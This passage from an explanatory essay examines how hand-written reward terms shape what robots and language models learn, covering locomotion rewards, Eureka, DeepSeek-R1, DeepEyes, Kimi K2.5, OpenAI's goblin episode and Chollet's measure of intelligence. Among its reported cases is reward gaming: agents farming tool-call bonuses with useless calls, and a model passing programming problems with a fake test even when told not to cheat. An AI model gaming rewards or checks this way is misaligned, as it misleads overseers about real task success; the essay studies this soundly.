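where v is its forward speed, n runs from 1 when it is upright to −1 when it is upside down, and u is the vector of motor commands.

This body learned to jump gaps and steer around walls. A simpler two-legged walker, which could move only forwards, backwards, up and down, learned to jump hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms. It learned to crouch even though its reward fell as its torso moved away from a height of 1.2 metres above its feet. Sinking to 0.8 metres reduced the reward by 0.4 per step, but walking at one metre per second added 10. A walker that did not crouch would have stopped at the platform and lost most of its reward.

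Both bodies learned these skills with little variation between training runs. For the humanoid, Heess and colleagues obtained some good policies on every terrain, but results varied widely between runs with identical settings, and some gaits were, in their words, "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory". Learning also tended to be sensitive to the reward function and to the rule for ending an episode after a fall. A reward for progress may be enough for a body with few ways to move, but the humanoid has 28 degrees of freedom and can earn that reward in many odd ways.

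The designers still influenced the agents' learning by choosing what to put in the courses. A gap in the floor makes jumping worthwhile even without a reward term for jumping. The walker also improved faster when the hurdles grew gradually higher along the course than when low and high hurdles were mixed. All of this happened in simulation, so the designers didn't have to consider whether a real motor could survive the resulting gait.

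### One energy cost, three gaits

Fu, Kumar and colleagues tested a simple reward on a physical robot in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021). Biologists had explained why horses change from walk to trot to gallop by the energy each gait uses at each speed. The team asked whether a robot that had to save energy would arrive at similar gaits.

The reward for the A1, a 12-kilogram four-legged robot, had three parts. The robot lost reward for missing a target speed, drifting sideways or turning. It also lost 0.04 times the mechanical power of its motors, which is torque times joint speed, summed over the 12 joints. It received a bonus of 20 times the target speed for every time step on which it had not fallen.

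The bonus for staying up exactly offsets the penalty for standing still. With a target of 0.375 metres per second, a motionless robot loses 20 × 0.375 = 7.5 for missing the target and gains 7.5 from the bonus, so its reward is zero. A robot that walks at the target speed gets 7.5 minus the energy penalty. During training, the robot first learned to stand still and only later to move.

The team trained a separate policy for each of three speeds, with the same weights. Different gaits appeared:

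| Target speed (m/s) | Gait learned | Speed on the real robot (m/s) | Energy per metre in simulation | Same, with a programmed gait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | Walk, one foot at a time | 0.396 | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 | Trot, diagonal feet together | 0.914 | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 | Bounce, with all feet briefly off the ground | 1.714 | 90.7 | 93.9 |

The programmed gaits came from a conventional controller that follows a fixed order of footfalls and does not directly minimise energy. The learned walk used 65 percent less energy than the programmed one, but the learned bounce used only 3 percent less. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the controller's slow walk was inefficient than that learning saves energy in general. The team also ran the programmed gaits at a range of speeds and found that each was efficient only within part of that range, which matters more for the team's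 claim.

Without the energy term, the robot tapped its feet on the ground at high frequency, which wastes energy and could burn out real motors. In one simulated run it fell off the terrain after four seconds. With the energy term included, torque, foot slip and other quantities that designers usually penalise separately also decreased during training, although the reward had no terms for them.

The energy term was not sufficient by itself. When the team trained on perfectly flat ground instead of slightly bumpy ground, all ten runs ended in tilted, unstable gaits. A single policy trained on all speeds learned only to walk and trot. To get one policy that could change between all three gaits, the team trained it partly to copy the three special

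 policies, then gradually reduced the copying to zero.

### Is an energy cost less hand-specified?

A reward for half a second of air time, or for diagonal feet moving together, already specifies part of the gait. Fu and colleagues' energy term does not refer to feet, and the same weight of 0.04 produced a different footfall pattern at each speed, so the designers could not have encoded the three gaits in that weight. The owner of a battery-powered robot also cares directly about energy use, so the term belongs partly to the task reward.

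The designers had good reason to expect the energy penalty to work, because biologists had already linked animal gaits to energy. They also chose the bumps, the bonus, the three target speeds and the rule that ended an episode when the robot tilted too far. An energy penalty is less specific about the gait than an air-time term, but the training as a whole still contains a good deal of human knowledge. The penalty deserves more credit than an air-time term mainly because it applies to cases its designers did not have in mind.

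Results on other robots support this to some extent. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, used a four-term reward that included a physical model of the energy lost in electric motors. They tested their framework on three main robots and deployed it on ten more. ANYmal's cost of transport, the energy it uses per unit of weight and distance, was 32 percent lower than with the best earlier methods.

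*ECO* (2026) replaces the energy weight with a limit. A humanoid has to walk while using less than 60 joules, which is easier for a designer to interpret than a weight of 0.04. The robot learned to walk with straighter knees than robots trained or controlled in two other ways, though no listed constraint requires straight knees. It also seemed to stomp less, but this is weaker evidence for the effect of the energy limit, because the designers separately constrained how fast the feet hit the ground. They also limited foot clearance and deviation from a reference motion.

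The task term can also give the agent more or less freedom in how it moves. In *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026), the main reward depends on where the robot is at the end of an episode, not on how fast it moves, so the robot can slow down before a gap or climb with its knees. The designers still added a reward for moving towards the goal, to help exploration. They restricted every weight to a power of ten, which leaves much less room to tune the reward to produce a preferred gait.

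### Shorter rewards for humanoids

Reward functions for humanoid robots have often had more than 20 terms. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) cut this to fewer than ten for two commercial robots, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. The robot earns reward for following the commanded speed and turning rate, for lifting its feet to a target height during each swing and for not falling. It loses reward for unusual joint positions, a tilted torso, jerky actions, and feet that cross or point in different directions.

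With this reward, both robots learned in simulation to walk on rough ground while being pushed, in 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Seo and colleagues then demonstrated policies on the real robots but gave no figures for falls or speed errors, so the evidence that the short reward works on hardware is good but not precise. A real G1 also completed a dance of more than two minutes, but its policy had learned by tracking a recorded human motion, which specifies the movement far more closely than any walking reward does.

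Their experiments compare learning algorithms, not short and long rewards, so they don't show that the shorter list of reward terms explains the 15-minute training time. The list still includes a separate term for foot height, and it doesn't contain all the guidance the robot received. Seo and colleagues mirrored the robot's experiences to encourage a symmetrical gait, and ended the episode if anything but a foot touched the ground. They also raised the penalties gradually as the robot learned to stay up longer, much as MacGlashan and colleagues did with the penalty for falling. Moving a preference from the reward to the training procedure shortens the list without leaving more for the agent to discover.

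Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *STRIDE*, changed the reward for a different reason. They want robots to learn on the hardware itself, where a robot cannot easily measure its own speed, so their reward needs only the onboard motion sensor. In simulation, the G1 and T1 learned to walk from 14 minutes of experience. This is a much stricter measure than Seo and colleagues' 15 minutes, which counts computing time while thousands of simulated robots practised in parallel. Stiffer joint control and mirrored experience helped the robots learn this quickly. Learning took over an hour without these two components, which also reduced falls during training by 81 percent.

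Recorded human movement can replace some style terms. *TAGA* (2026) combines hand-written terms with an adversarial motion prior, a reward from a second network trained to distinguish the robot's movements from motion-capture data. The reward is higher when the robot's movement resembles the recordings. Designers then don't have to describe a natural gait in formulas, but a gait that is natural for a person may not suit a robot. In *GaitSpan* (2026), a humanoid trained with such a prior spent substantial time with both feet off the ground even at walking speed. A policy that started from the robot's own walk and gradually extended it to higher speeds kept at least one foot on the ground when moving slowly.

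### Reward code written by language models

Language models can write reward functions for robots as well as for racing agents. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the source code of the simulation, without any existing reward. The search then went as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions as computer code.
2. The system trains a policy with each one that runs.
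3. A fitness function, which measures success at the task, scores the policies.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, its score and a record of how each term's value changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

The team ran the five-round search five times per task, producing up to 400 reward functions for each task. Without the record of individual terms, the average normalised score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6 percent. GPT-4 can use the record, for instance, to find a term whose value never changes and rescale or replace it.

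Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with those written by the researchers who created the benchmarks. They report that Eureka did better on 83 percent of 29 simulated tasks, but their detailed results also count ties. Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on all nine tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in the other. Many of the winning rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, so the model was not simply rewriting familiar formulas.

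The human rewards had the advantage of training settings that experts had tuned for them. Eureka, however, tried hundreds of candidates and selected them by the same fitness function that later decided the comparison, and the human rewards did not go through an equivalent search. The experiment usefully shows that a language model with many attempts can outperform the rewards experts had published, but it does not compare the model and the experts on equal resources. This kind of search may also fit the reward to one training algorithm.

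Success in simulation did not automatically carry over to hardware. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, tested plain Eureka on a real Go1, a small four-legged robot, with a target of 2 metres per second, and the robot did not walk at all. They then told the language model to include reward terms for safety, smoothness and stability, and had it choose how much to vary friction, mass and other physical properties during training. The best resulting policy reached 1.83 metres per second and the average was 1.66, compared with 1.32 for a human-designed setup.

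The ablations help separate the two changes. With the new reward but no variation in the physics, the robot reached 1.21 metres per second, so the request for safety terms accounts for most of the improvement over zero. With the new reward and the human-designed variation, it reached 1.35, almost the same as with the fully human setup. The language model therefore seems to have outperformed people on this task mainly because of its choice of physical variation, not because it wrote a better reward.

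Newer systems change how the search learns from failure. *RF-Agent* (2026) organises the candidate rewards as a tree and searches it. *RDA* (2026) analyses the robot's motion visually to give the language model information about how an attempt failed, as well as which numbers were low. In *Hyperagents* (2026), agents practise writing rewards for a walking task, then write them for a different task in which a simulated robot dog has to raise its torso as high as possible. Rewarding torso height, the obvious choice, always produces a dog that stands as tall as it can. Getting it to jump would probably require rewarding the intermediate movements too.

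All these systems still produce engineered rewards. A person writes the task description and the success measure, and often much more. *RDA* prompts its Eureka baseline to write a weighted sum of terms, each scaled between 0 and 1, plus a large reward for success. In DrEureka, a person had to ask for smooth, safe movement. In another Eureka experiment, people commented in plain English on how a simulated humanoid ran, and GPT-4 revised the reward based on their comments. Most of 20 volunteers preferred the resulting gait, although it was slower. The people commenting were specifying a gait in English, just as designers specify one when they write an air-time term.

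The language model may also take its reward terms from earlier human work. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), an AI agent ran experiments on a four-legged robot largely by finding reward terms in public code, transferring them and adjusting them. If the agent copies an air-time term, the robot has not discovered long steps on its own, just as it would not have if a person had typed the formula. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) points out that people can read reward code and compare versions line by line, which they cannot do with a change in a network's parameters. Anyone who wants to know whether a robot's high step had its own reward can therefore look for the term in the code, whether a person or a model wrote it.

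## Language models: bonuses for format, tool use and parallel work

Language models can write rewards, but they can also be the agents that learn from them. The model is then the policy, and its actions are the tokens (words or pieces of words) it writes. In training on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems or programs that must pass tests, the model writes several answers to each question and a program scores them. Training makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. A designer can add a bonus to the score, such as one for using a set format or calling a tool.

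A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others to the same question. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the formula

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where r is the answer's total reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Answers with a positive A become more likely.

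Dividing by the standard deviation can give a small bonus a large effect. Suppose all 16 of a model's attempts at a question are correct and four of them call a tool. With a bonus of 0.01 for using the tool, those four get an advantage A of about 1.7 and the other twelve about −0.6. A bonus of 1 would give exactly the same values, because the rewards differ only by the bonus. If half the answers were wrong, the 0.01 would hardly matter. The effect of a bonus therefore depends on both its weight and how often the answers tie on correctness.

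### DeepSeek-R1: rewards for format and language

DeepSeek trained the model R1-Zero from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning between two tags that mark it as thinking. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

The reward in *DeepSeek-R1* included a format term, which the paper's introduction leaves out when it describes the reward as based solely on correctness. But this term did not depend on what the model wrote between the tags, so one line of reasoning received the same format reward as ten pages.

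During training, the model nevertheless began to write much longer answers in which it checked its work, reconsidered earlier steps and tried other approaches. It suddenly began to use "wait" much more often when it reconsidered a step. None of these habits had its own reward term, just as creep blocking had none for OpenAI's 2v2 model.

DeepSeek's training settings contributed to the longer answers, which the company attributes entirely to the model's own adaptation. After 8,200 steps, the team doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found another influence in GRPO, which spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over all its tokens, so a long wrong answer loses less per token than a short one.

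Liu and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote self-reflective passages before any reinforcement learning. Training could therefore make an existing behavior more frequent and useful, which is easier than discovering it.

R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which made it hard to read. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

number of words in the target language / total number of words.

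If 950 of 1,000 words are in the target language, the model earns 0.95. DeepSeek tested this term on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters and found that it slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek kept the term anyway because people prefer reasoning they can read. Like GT Sophy's collision penalties, the term describes something the designers wanted for its own sake.

*Think Natively* (2025) trained a small model to reason in several languages. Removing the language-consistency reward made the model more accurate, but it then answered every question in English, because the remaining reward was for correct answers in any language.

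### DeepEyes: a bonus for zooming in

Other designers use a bonus to get a model to use a tool. In *DeepEyes*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, to zoom in on details. The model writes the coordinates of a region, receives an enlarged crop and continues reasoning. In early attempts it rarely zoomed, and when it did, it often chose a poor region.

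The team therefore gave a bonus for zooming, but only when the final answer was correct:

R = R_correct + R_format + (R_tool, if the answer is correct and the model zoomed at least once).

To see what the condition changes, let p be the chance of a correct answer without zooming and q the chance with it. A correct answer earns 1 and the bonus is b. Leaving out the format reward, an unconditional bonus makes zooming worthwhile when

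q + b > p,

while a conditional bonus makes it worthwhile when

q × (1 + b) > p.

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, zooming adds a bonus of 0.5, and the model is right 40% of the time without zooming. If the bonus is unconditional, the model gains from zooming even if it then gets every answer wrong. If the bonus is given only for correct answers, the model gains from zooming when it is then right more than about 27% of the time. The conditional bonus therefore doesn't favour zooming that leaves every answer wrong, but it can still favour zooming that makes the answers somewhat worse. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version of the conditional reward, with a bonus of 1, as a baseline. At that size, using a tool raises the expected reward as long as the model remains more than half as likely to be correct as it would be without the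 tool.

Zheng and colleagues compared the two kinds of bonus with no bonus at all. The tests, V* and HR-Bench, ask about small objects in very large images, and the scores are percentages:

| Training | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.2 | 68.8 | 65.3 |
| No tool bonus | 87.4 | 53.4 | 55.4 |
| Unconditional bonus | 87.4 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| Conditional bonus | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 |
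| Reasoning in text only, no zooming | 88.5 | 75.4 | 60.8 |

Without a bonus for zooming, the model soon stopped doing it. With a bonus given regardless of the result, it kept zooming a little, but no more often over time. With a bonus given only when the result was correct, it zoomed more and more at first. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the reward for using a tool has to depend on a correct result.

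The scores support a weaker conclusion, because most of the gain on HR-Bench came from having any bonus. Making the bonus conditional added only 0.8 to 3 points. The model without a bonus is also an odd baseline. It had stopped zooming, yet it scored 22 points lower on HR-Bench 4K than the model trained to reason only in text, and lower than the original model, so something else may have gone wrong in that run. DeepEyes scored slightly lower than the text-only model on HR-Bench 4K, slightly higher on V* and about 12 points higher on HR-Bench 8K, so the tool seems to have helped most with the largest images.

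Zheng and colleagues write that the ability to think with images "emerges natively", meaning that the model saw no worked examples of zooming. But the bonus kept the model zooming, and the team chose some training questions because zooming in on the right region would help answer them. The model's choice of region is better evidence that it learned from results, because any region earned the same bonus if the answer was correct.

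Training lasted 80 steps. The model zoomed very often from about step 20 to step 45, then zoomed less while its accuracy stayed high. The team interprets the decline as a sign that the model had learned to zoom only when it needed to. A simpler explanation is that one zoom earns the same bonus as six. The reward formula gives no incentive to answer without zooming, because a correct answer always earns more with a zoom.

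### Using tools more without answering better

*Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) reports the same tendency in later experiments. A model trained without a tool bonus gradually stopped using its tools almost entirely, while its accuracy improved. With DeepEyes' bonus, tool use rose rapidly towards 100 percent, but accuracy on a test of spatial reasoning increased only modestly, to 59.9 percent.

In *Screenshots or Tools?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined why extra tool use may not help. Their agent can operate a computer by clicking and typing as a person would, or by calling a tool that, for example, changes a spreadsheet directly. It called a tool in only 24 percent of the tasks where a suitable one was available.

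The agent earned a bonus for each new tool call that ran without an error, whether or not the call completed the task. It earned nothing for repeating a call or for making one that only read information. These limits prevented it from collecting the bonus by making the same call over and over, the way the CoastRunners boat kept hitting the same targets for points.

The team added the bonus of 0.1 directly to A at the steps where the agent earned it, because it would have had almost no effect as part of the total reward. Their version of GRPO spread that reward over all the steps of a long task, and they left out questions that the agent almost always got right or wrong, so the answers in a group rarely tied on correctness. The rest of A was typically about 0.07, so the bonus counted for more than success at the task at the steps where the agent earned it.

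Within 23 training steps, the agent's use of spreadsheet tools rose from 0.03 to 0.33, but it did not reliably solve any of the 48 held-out tasks it had previously failed. Fan and colleagues found that almost every tool call ran without an error, but many had no useful effect. None of the 23 find-and-replace calls or 16 format conversions did what the task needed. The software reported success even when a search matched nothing, so the agent still received the bonus.

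This was a single short run on 24 training tasks, so a longer one might have worked. But the team also raised tool use by training on successful examples and by adding instructions to the prompt, and neither improved accuracy. This supports their explanation that the agent lacked skill with the tools, not willingness to use them. With the creep block, by contrast, OpenAI could reward the agent for actually delaying the creeps.

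A bonus can also make answers worse. In *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026), one model earned a reward for tool calls that matched a suitable goal, whether or not it used the information they returned. Late in training, this reward kept rising while the model's reward for correct answers collapsed, and it made nearly four image searches per question. Models that also received a reward based on the information they obtained made about 0.5 searches per question and kept their accuracy.

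More specific bonuses have had better results. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) includes a bonus for calling tools with the expected names, whereas the bonus in DeepEyes only rewards the model for using a tool. Removing the bonus for expected names lowered the combined score on three benchmarks by about 9 points. The reward in *Synthesize and Reward* also penalises unnecessary calls, and removing that penalty lowered the score by about as much. On questions that need no tool, the model earns the full reward only if it calls none.

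### Kimi K2.5: rewards for working in parallel

A model can also learn to divide a task among several copies of itself. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a system in which an orchestrator model creates sub-agents that work in parallel. According to Moonshot's product site, Kimi, the system can use up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls per task.

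Training changes only the orchestrator, and the sub-agents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model. Moonshot chose this arrangement because a correct final answer does not mean that every sub-agent did well. The orchestrator's reward is

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf,

where r_perf measures success at the whole task. The other two terms each address a particular failure:

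- r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents. It is meant to prevent *serial collapse*, in which the orchestrator does everything itself and never learns to delegate.
- r_finish rewards it when sub-agents complete their subtasks. It is meant to prevent *spurious parallelism*, in which the orchestrator creates many sub-agents without dividing the work sensibly, just to earn the reward for parallel work.

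The finishing term only partly closes the loophole, because an orchestrator could still hand out trivial subtasks. Moonshot also gradually reduces both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero during training, so by the end only success at the task is rewarded.

An invented example shows how this annealing can work. Suppose the orchestrator succeeds 40 percent of the time when it works alone, but 20 percent when it first tries to delegate. If success earns a reward of 1 and delegating earns a bonus of 0.3, it averages 0.5 by delegating and 0.4 by working alone, so it practises delegating. If practice raises its success rate to 60 percent, delegating remains the better choice when the bonus reaches zero. If the rate is still 20 percent when the bonus falls below 0.2, the orchestrator does better by returning to working alone.

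Moonshot also gave the orchestrator a lasting reason to work in parallel. It limited each task by the number of *critical steps*, which counts the orchestrator's own steps and only those of the longest-running sub-agent in each group. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the total is 31. If it divides the same work into 17, 17 and 18 steps, the total is 19. Adding a sub-agent with a trivial job does not reduce the total. Many of the training tasks were also too long for one agent to finish within the limits. The orchestrator could therefore still earn more reward by delegating after the bonus was removed, so its continued use of sub-agents does not show that a habit can last without a reward.

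Adding sub-agents raised the system's score from 60.6 to 78.4 percent on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. The score rose from 72.7 to 79.0 percent on WideSearch, which requires collecting many pieces of information, and from 41.6 to 58.3 percent on Moonshot's own test. On WideSearch, the system with sub-agents also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, with the largest speedup at the highest score.

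The BrowseComp figure somewhat overstates the advantage. A single agent that discarded old material when its working memory filled scored 74.9 percent, only 3.5 points below the group. Moonshot suggests that sub-agents help partly in a similar way, because each keeps its own notes and returns only the relevant results.

All these comparisons measure the benefit of using sub-agents, not that of the two added reward terms. To measure the terms' benefit, Moonshot would have had to compare its orchestrator with one trained on r_perf alone. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out that Moonshot has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the training. That survey also describes r_parallel as a reward for real gains in speed, while Moonshot's report describes it as a reward for creating sub-agents. An orchestrator could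 exploit Moonshot's version much more easily, which would explain why the company added the finishing term and annealed both.

*Parason* (2026) rewards a single model for splitting its reasoning into parallel branches. It gives every incorrect answer a negative reward, so the model cannot make up for a wrong answer by branching more.

### What happens when the bonus ends

Annealing is useful only if the model keeps the good part of what it learned. *PRIOR* (2026) offers a theory of when a model keeps using tools if training rewards only correct answers. In its simplified model of training, tool use grows if the model is more accurate with a tool than without one, for example 60 percent compared with 50 percent. If those figures are reversed, tool use shrinks, even if the model can call tools correctly.

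This would explain why models without a bonus stopped using tools in the DeepEyes experiment and in *Diversity Over Frequency*. It also suggests that a temporary bonus has to make the model good enough with the tool before the bonus ends. If a model is equally accurate with and without the tool, a reward for correctness favors neither, so a useless habit could survive too.

The models in *PRIOR*, however, learned to use tools from worked examples, and the paper did not test a bonus. The models differed mainly in how much reasoning their examples contained before each tool call. With too little reasoning in its examples, a model could learn to call tools often without learning when they were useful.

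*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses temporary rewards. Its training method switches on six extra rewards one after another, drops each when it no longer brings enough improvement, and can return to an earlier version of the model. The order of the rewards made little difference to final performance. This result is useful to designers, but it does not show whether the model kept each rewarded habit after the reward ended.

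A direct test would be to train one model with a bonus, then remove the bonus and continue training for correctness alone. Researchers would then compare how often the behaviour appeared in that model and in one that had never received the bonus, on both familiar and new tasks. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* already uses these two stages, rewarding tool use in the first and only accurate answers in the second.

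### The goblins that spread

A reward can also affect behaviour in situations where the designers never applied it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an example from ChatGPT. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked the model's verbal habits and found that it used "goblin" 175 percent more often than before and "gremlin" 52 percent more often.

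The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities that users could select. Its instructions were to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI examined, a reward intended to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the answers with those words.

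This explained the mentions of goblins in Nerdy responses but not those elsewhere, since OpenAI had applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality. The team therefore tracked the words during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model.

OpenAI also describes how later training could strengthen the habit. The company used some of the model's own answers as examples in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the examples it is given. If a rewarded answer mentioned a goblin and became an example, the next round of training directly taught the model to mention goblins. OpenAI found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons unusually often.

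The evidence that the reward favoured goblins is strong, because OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks. The evidence for the spread is less direct, because mentions could have risen together for some other reason, and OpenAI does not report training a model without the Nerdy reward to check. However, the examples in the fine-tuning data are a plausible route for the spread.

DeepSeek's count of words and the bonus in DeepEyes are fixed formulas, whereas the Nerdy reward was meant to judge a whole style. OpenAI does not explain how it calculated the reward, but nobody had deliberately included a term for goblins. Nobody could therefore have found the cause by reading a list of terms, as one can with a walking robot's reward for lifting its feet.

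The case is still relevant to added incentives, because OpenAI added the Nerdy reward to encourage a particular kind of behaviour in a particular setting. The model learned something that happened to earn reward there. A fixed formula can have the same problem. For example, a bonus for tool calls also rewards whatever phrases usually come before a call.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. Mentions of creatures dropped in GPT-5.4, but OpenAI attributes the drop to the personality's retirement, so it doesn't show that the model no longer had a tendency to mention them.

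GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and it does not say whether that training included the Nerdy reward, so the habit may not have outlasted its reward. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention goblins or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", according to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*.

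### Testing how far a habit spreads

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (October 2026), Zhao, Wu and colleagues reproduced the spread of the word "goblin" under controlled conditions. They fine-tuned small models on answers that included the word "Goblin", always with the same system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's question). They then tested the models with other system prompts.

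After training with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Llama-3.1-8B mentioned goblins in 60.1 percent of its answers with that prompt and in 50.5 percent with others. When it was trained with some other prompts, the habit spread much less beyond the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely a prompt resembles the model's default character, which they measured from the model's internal activity before training. Across 120 fine-tuned models and four habits, including flattery and reward hacking, a habit tended to spread further when the training prompt was closer to the default, with an average correlation of 0.72 for one model family and 0.59 for the other.

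On this account, the habit of mentioning goblins should have stayed mostly within a distinctive personality such as Nerdy. But Zhao and colleagues also found that earlier training can make later habits spread more. They first taught a model to mention goblins without any system prompt, then taught it flattery with a specific one. The earlier training reduced the gap in flattery between that prompt and the others from 20.7 to 7.4 percentage points. Commercial models go through many stages of training, so this could help explain why the goblin habit spread in OpenAI's models.

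These models learned their habits by copying examples rather than by earning a bonus. The team's reinforcement learning experiment is closer to the case of an added reward, although it tested a loophole in the task reward. The team trained a model on programming problems with a grader that also accepted a fake test the model wrote. After training, the model exploited this loophole in 49.8 percent of its answers, and in 53.6 percent when the prompt explicitly forbade cheating. The experiment shows that a rewarded behaviour can carry over to new instructions. Because all the problems were programming tasks, it does not show whether the behaviour carries over to new kinds of task.

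Zhao and colleagues largely prevented the spread by penalising the model during training if its answers without a system prompt changed. In the programming experiment, this reduced cheating to at most 0.2 percent with every prompt they tested, and accuracy with the training prompt was 44.2 percent, compared with 45.4 percent without the penalty. In the goblin experiment, Llama mentioned goblins in 64.0 percent of answers with the training prompt and 6.1 percent with others. A similar penalty might have confined goblin mentions in OpenAI's models to the Nerdy personality, but the reward would still have favoured them there.

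## What a high score shows when the reward was written for the task

When OpenAI's 1v1 bot beat Dendi in August 2017, and OpenAI announced that it had learned the game from scratch, a spectator could have taken the win as support for three claims:

- The agent has the skill.
- The agent discovered the skill by itself.
- The training method would discover comparable skills in other tasks.

The creep-blocking reward does not weaken the first claim, since the bot did slow its creeps and win under the rules of that match. The other two claims lose support, because a bot with such a reward would probably learn to block whether or not its training method could have discovered blocking without it.

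A good creep block is weaker evidence that a method can discover creep blocking when the agent was given a special reward for it. As an invented example, suppose that without this reward, a method capable of the discovery produces a good block in 90 percent of projects, and an incapable method produces one by luck in 5 percent. A good block is then 18 times as likely with the capable method as with the incapable one. With the reward, the figures might be 95 and 85 percent, making a good block only about 1.1 times as likely with the capable method.

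A hand-specified reward term weakens the evidence of discovery only for the behaviour it rewards. The 1v1 bot's out-of-sight razes are as good a sign of discovery as they would have been without the creep-block reward. A term can also reward a result without specifying how to achieve it. If the reward is for delaying the creeps, the agent still has to discover the zigzag movement that delays them.

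The third claim depends on what counts as the method. If the method includes people who know the game well enough to write its rewards, then success in another game also requires people who know that game well enough to write its rewards.

### Buying skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that developers can raise a system's skill at a known task without making the system any more general, either by building in knowledge, which he calls priors, or by supplying unlimited training data. An extreme case is a large lookup table that stores a good action for each situation in its training data and, in a new situation, uses the action stored for the most similar one. With enough data it could play any video game, but it would fail in any situation that had no close match in the table.

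Chollet defines generalisation as the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. He calls it *system-centric* if the situations are new to the system, and *developer-aware* if they are new to its developers as well. The players who lured the 1v1 bot's creeps out of their lane were testing something close to developer-aware generalisation, since apparently neither the bot nor its developers had prepared for this tactic.

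Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalisation. Local generalisation covers new cases from a known range, such as new levels of the same game. Broad generalisation covers a wide category of related tasks, including situations the developers could not have foreseen. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes

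skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

The three quantities other than skill are defined using the lengths of computer programs. Suppose the shortest program that plays a game well takes 1,000 bits to write from scratch, but only 700 bits if it can use what the untrained system already contains. The system's priors for that game are then 0.3. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives in training, measured on the same scale. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the good program still missing when both the untrained system and the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training situations are available. In general nobody can compute these shortest lengths, so the formula is more useful as a guide to what to control for than for measurement.

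A hand-written reward term has no obvious place in this formula. If it counts as part of the system that the developers built, it raises the priors and may lower the generalisation difficulty, so the same skill earns a lower rating. If it counts as part of the task's feedback, it could raise the rating, because the agent may reach the same skill with less experience. The first reading fits Chollet's purpose better, since a creep-block reward contains the developers' knowledge of Dota 2. Under either reading, comparing two agents is fair only if both had similar help.

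Chollet uses OpenAI Five as an example of skill gained through huge amounts of practice. It had trained on 45,000 years of play when it beat top players. He calls it very brittle because within days ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably. The public games only partly support this, since very few teams beat it. His objection that the agent could play only a small share of the game's heroes is stronger. He proposes measuring how much practice such an agent needs to master new heroes or, as a harder test, a different game of the same kind, such as League of Legends. A strong human player can play a new hero at a high level on the first try.

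### Replies to Chollet

Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when the task itself is the goal. A studio that wants good opponents for a racing game doesn't need an agent that can also play chess. His definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills is also open to dispute. The 2024 dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* accepts such efficiency as one sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word.

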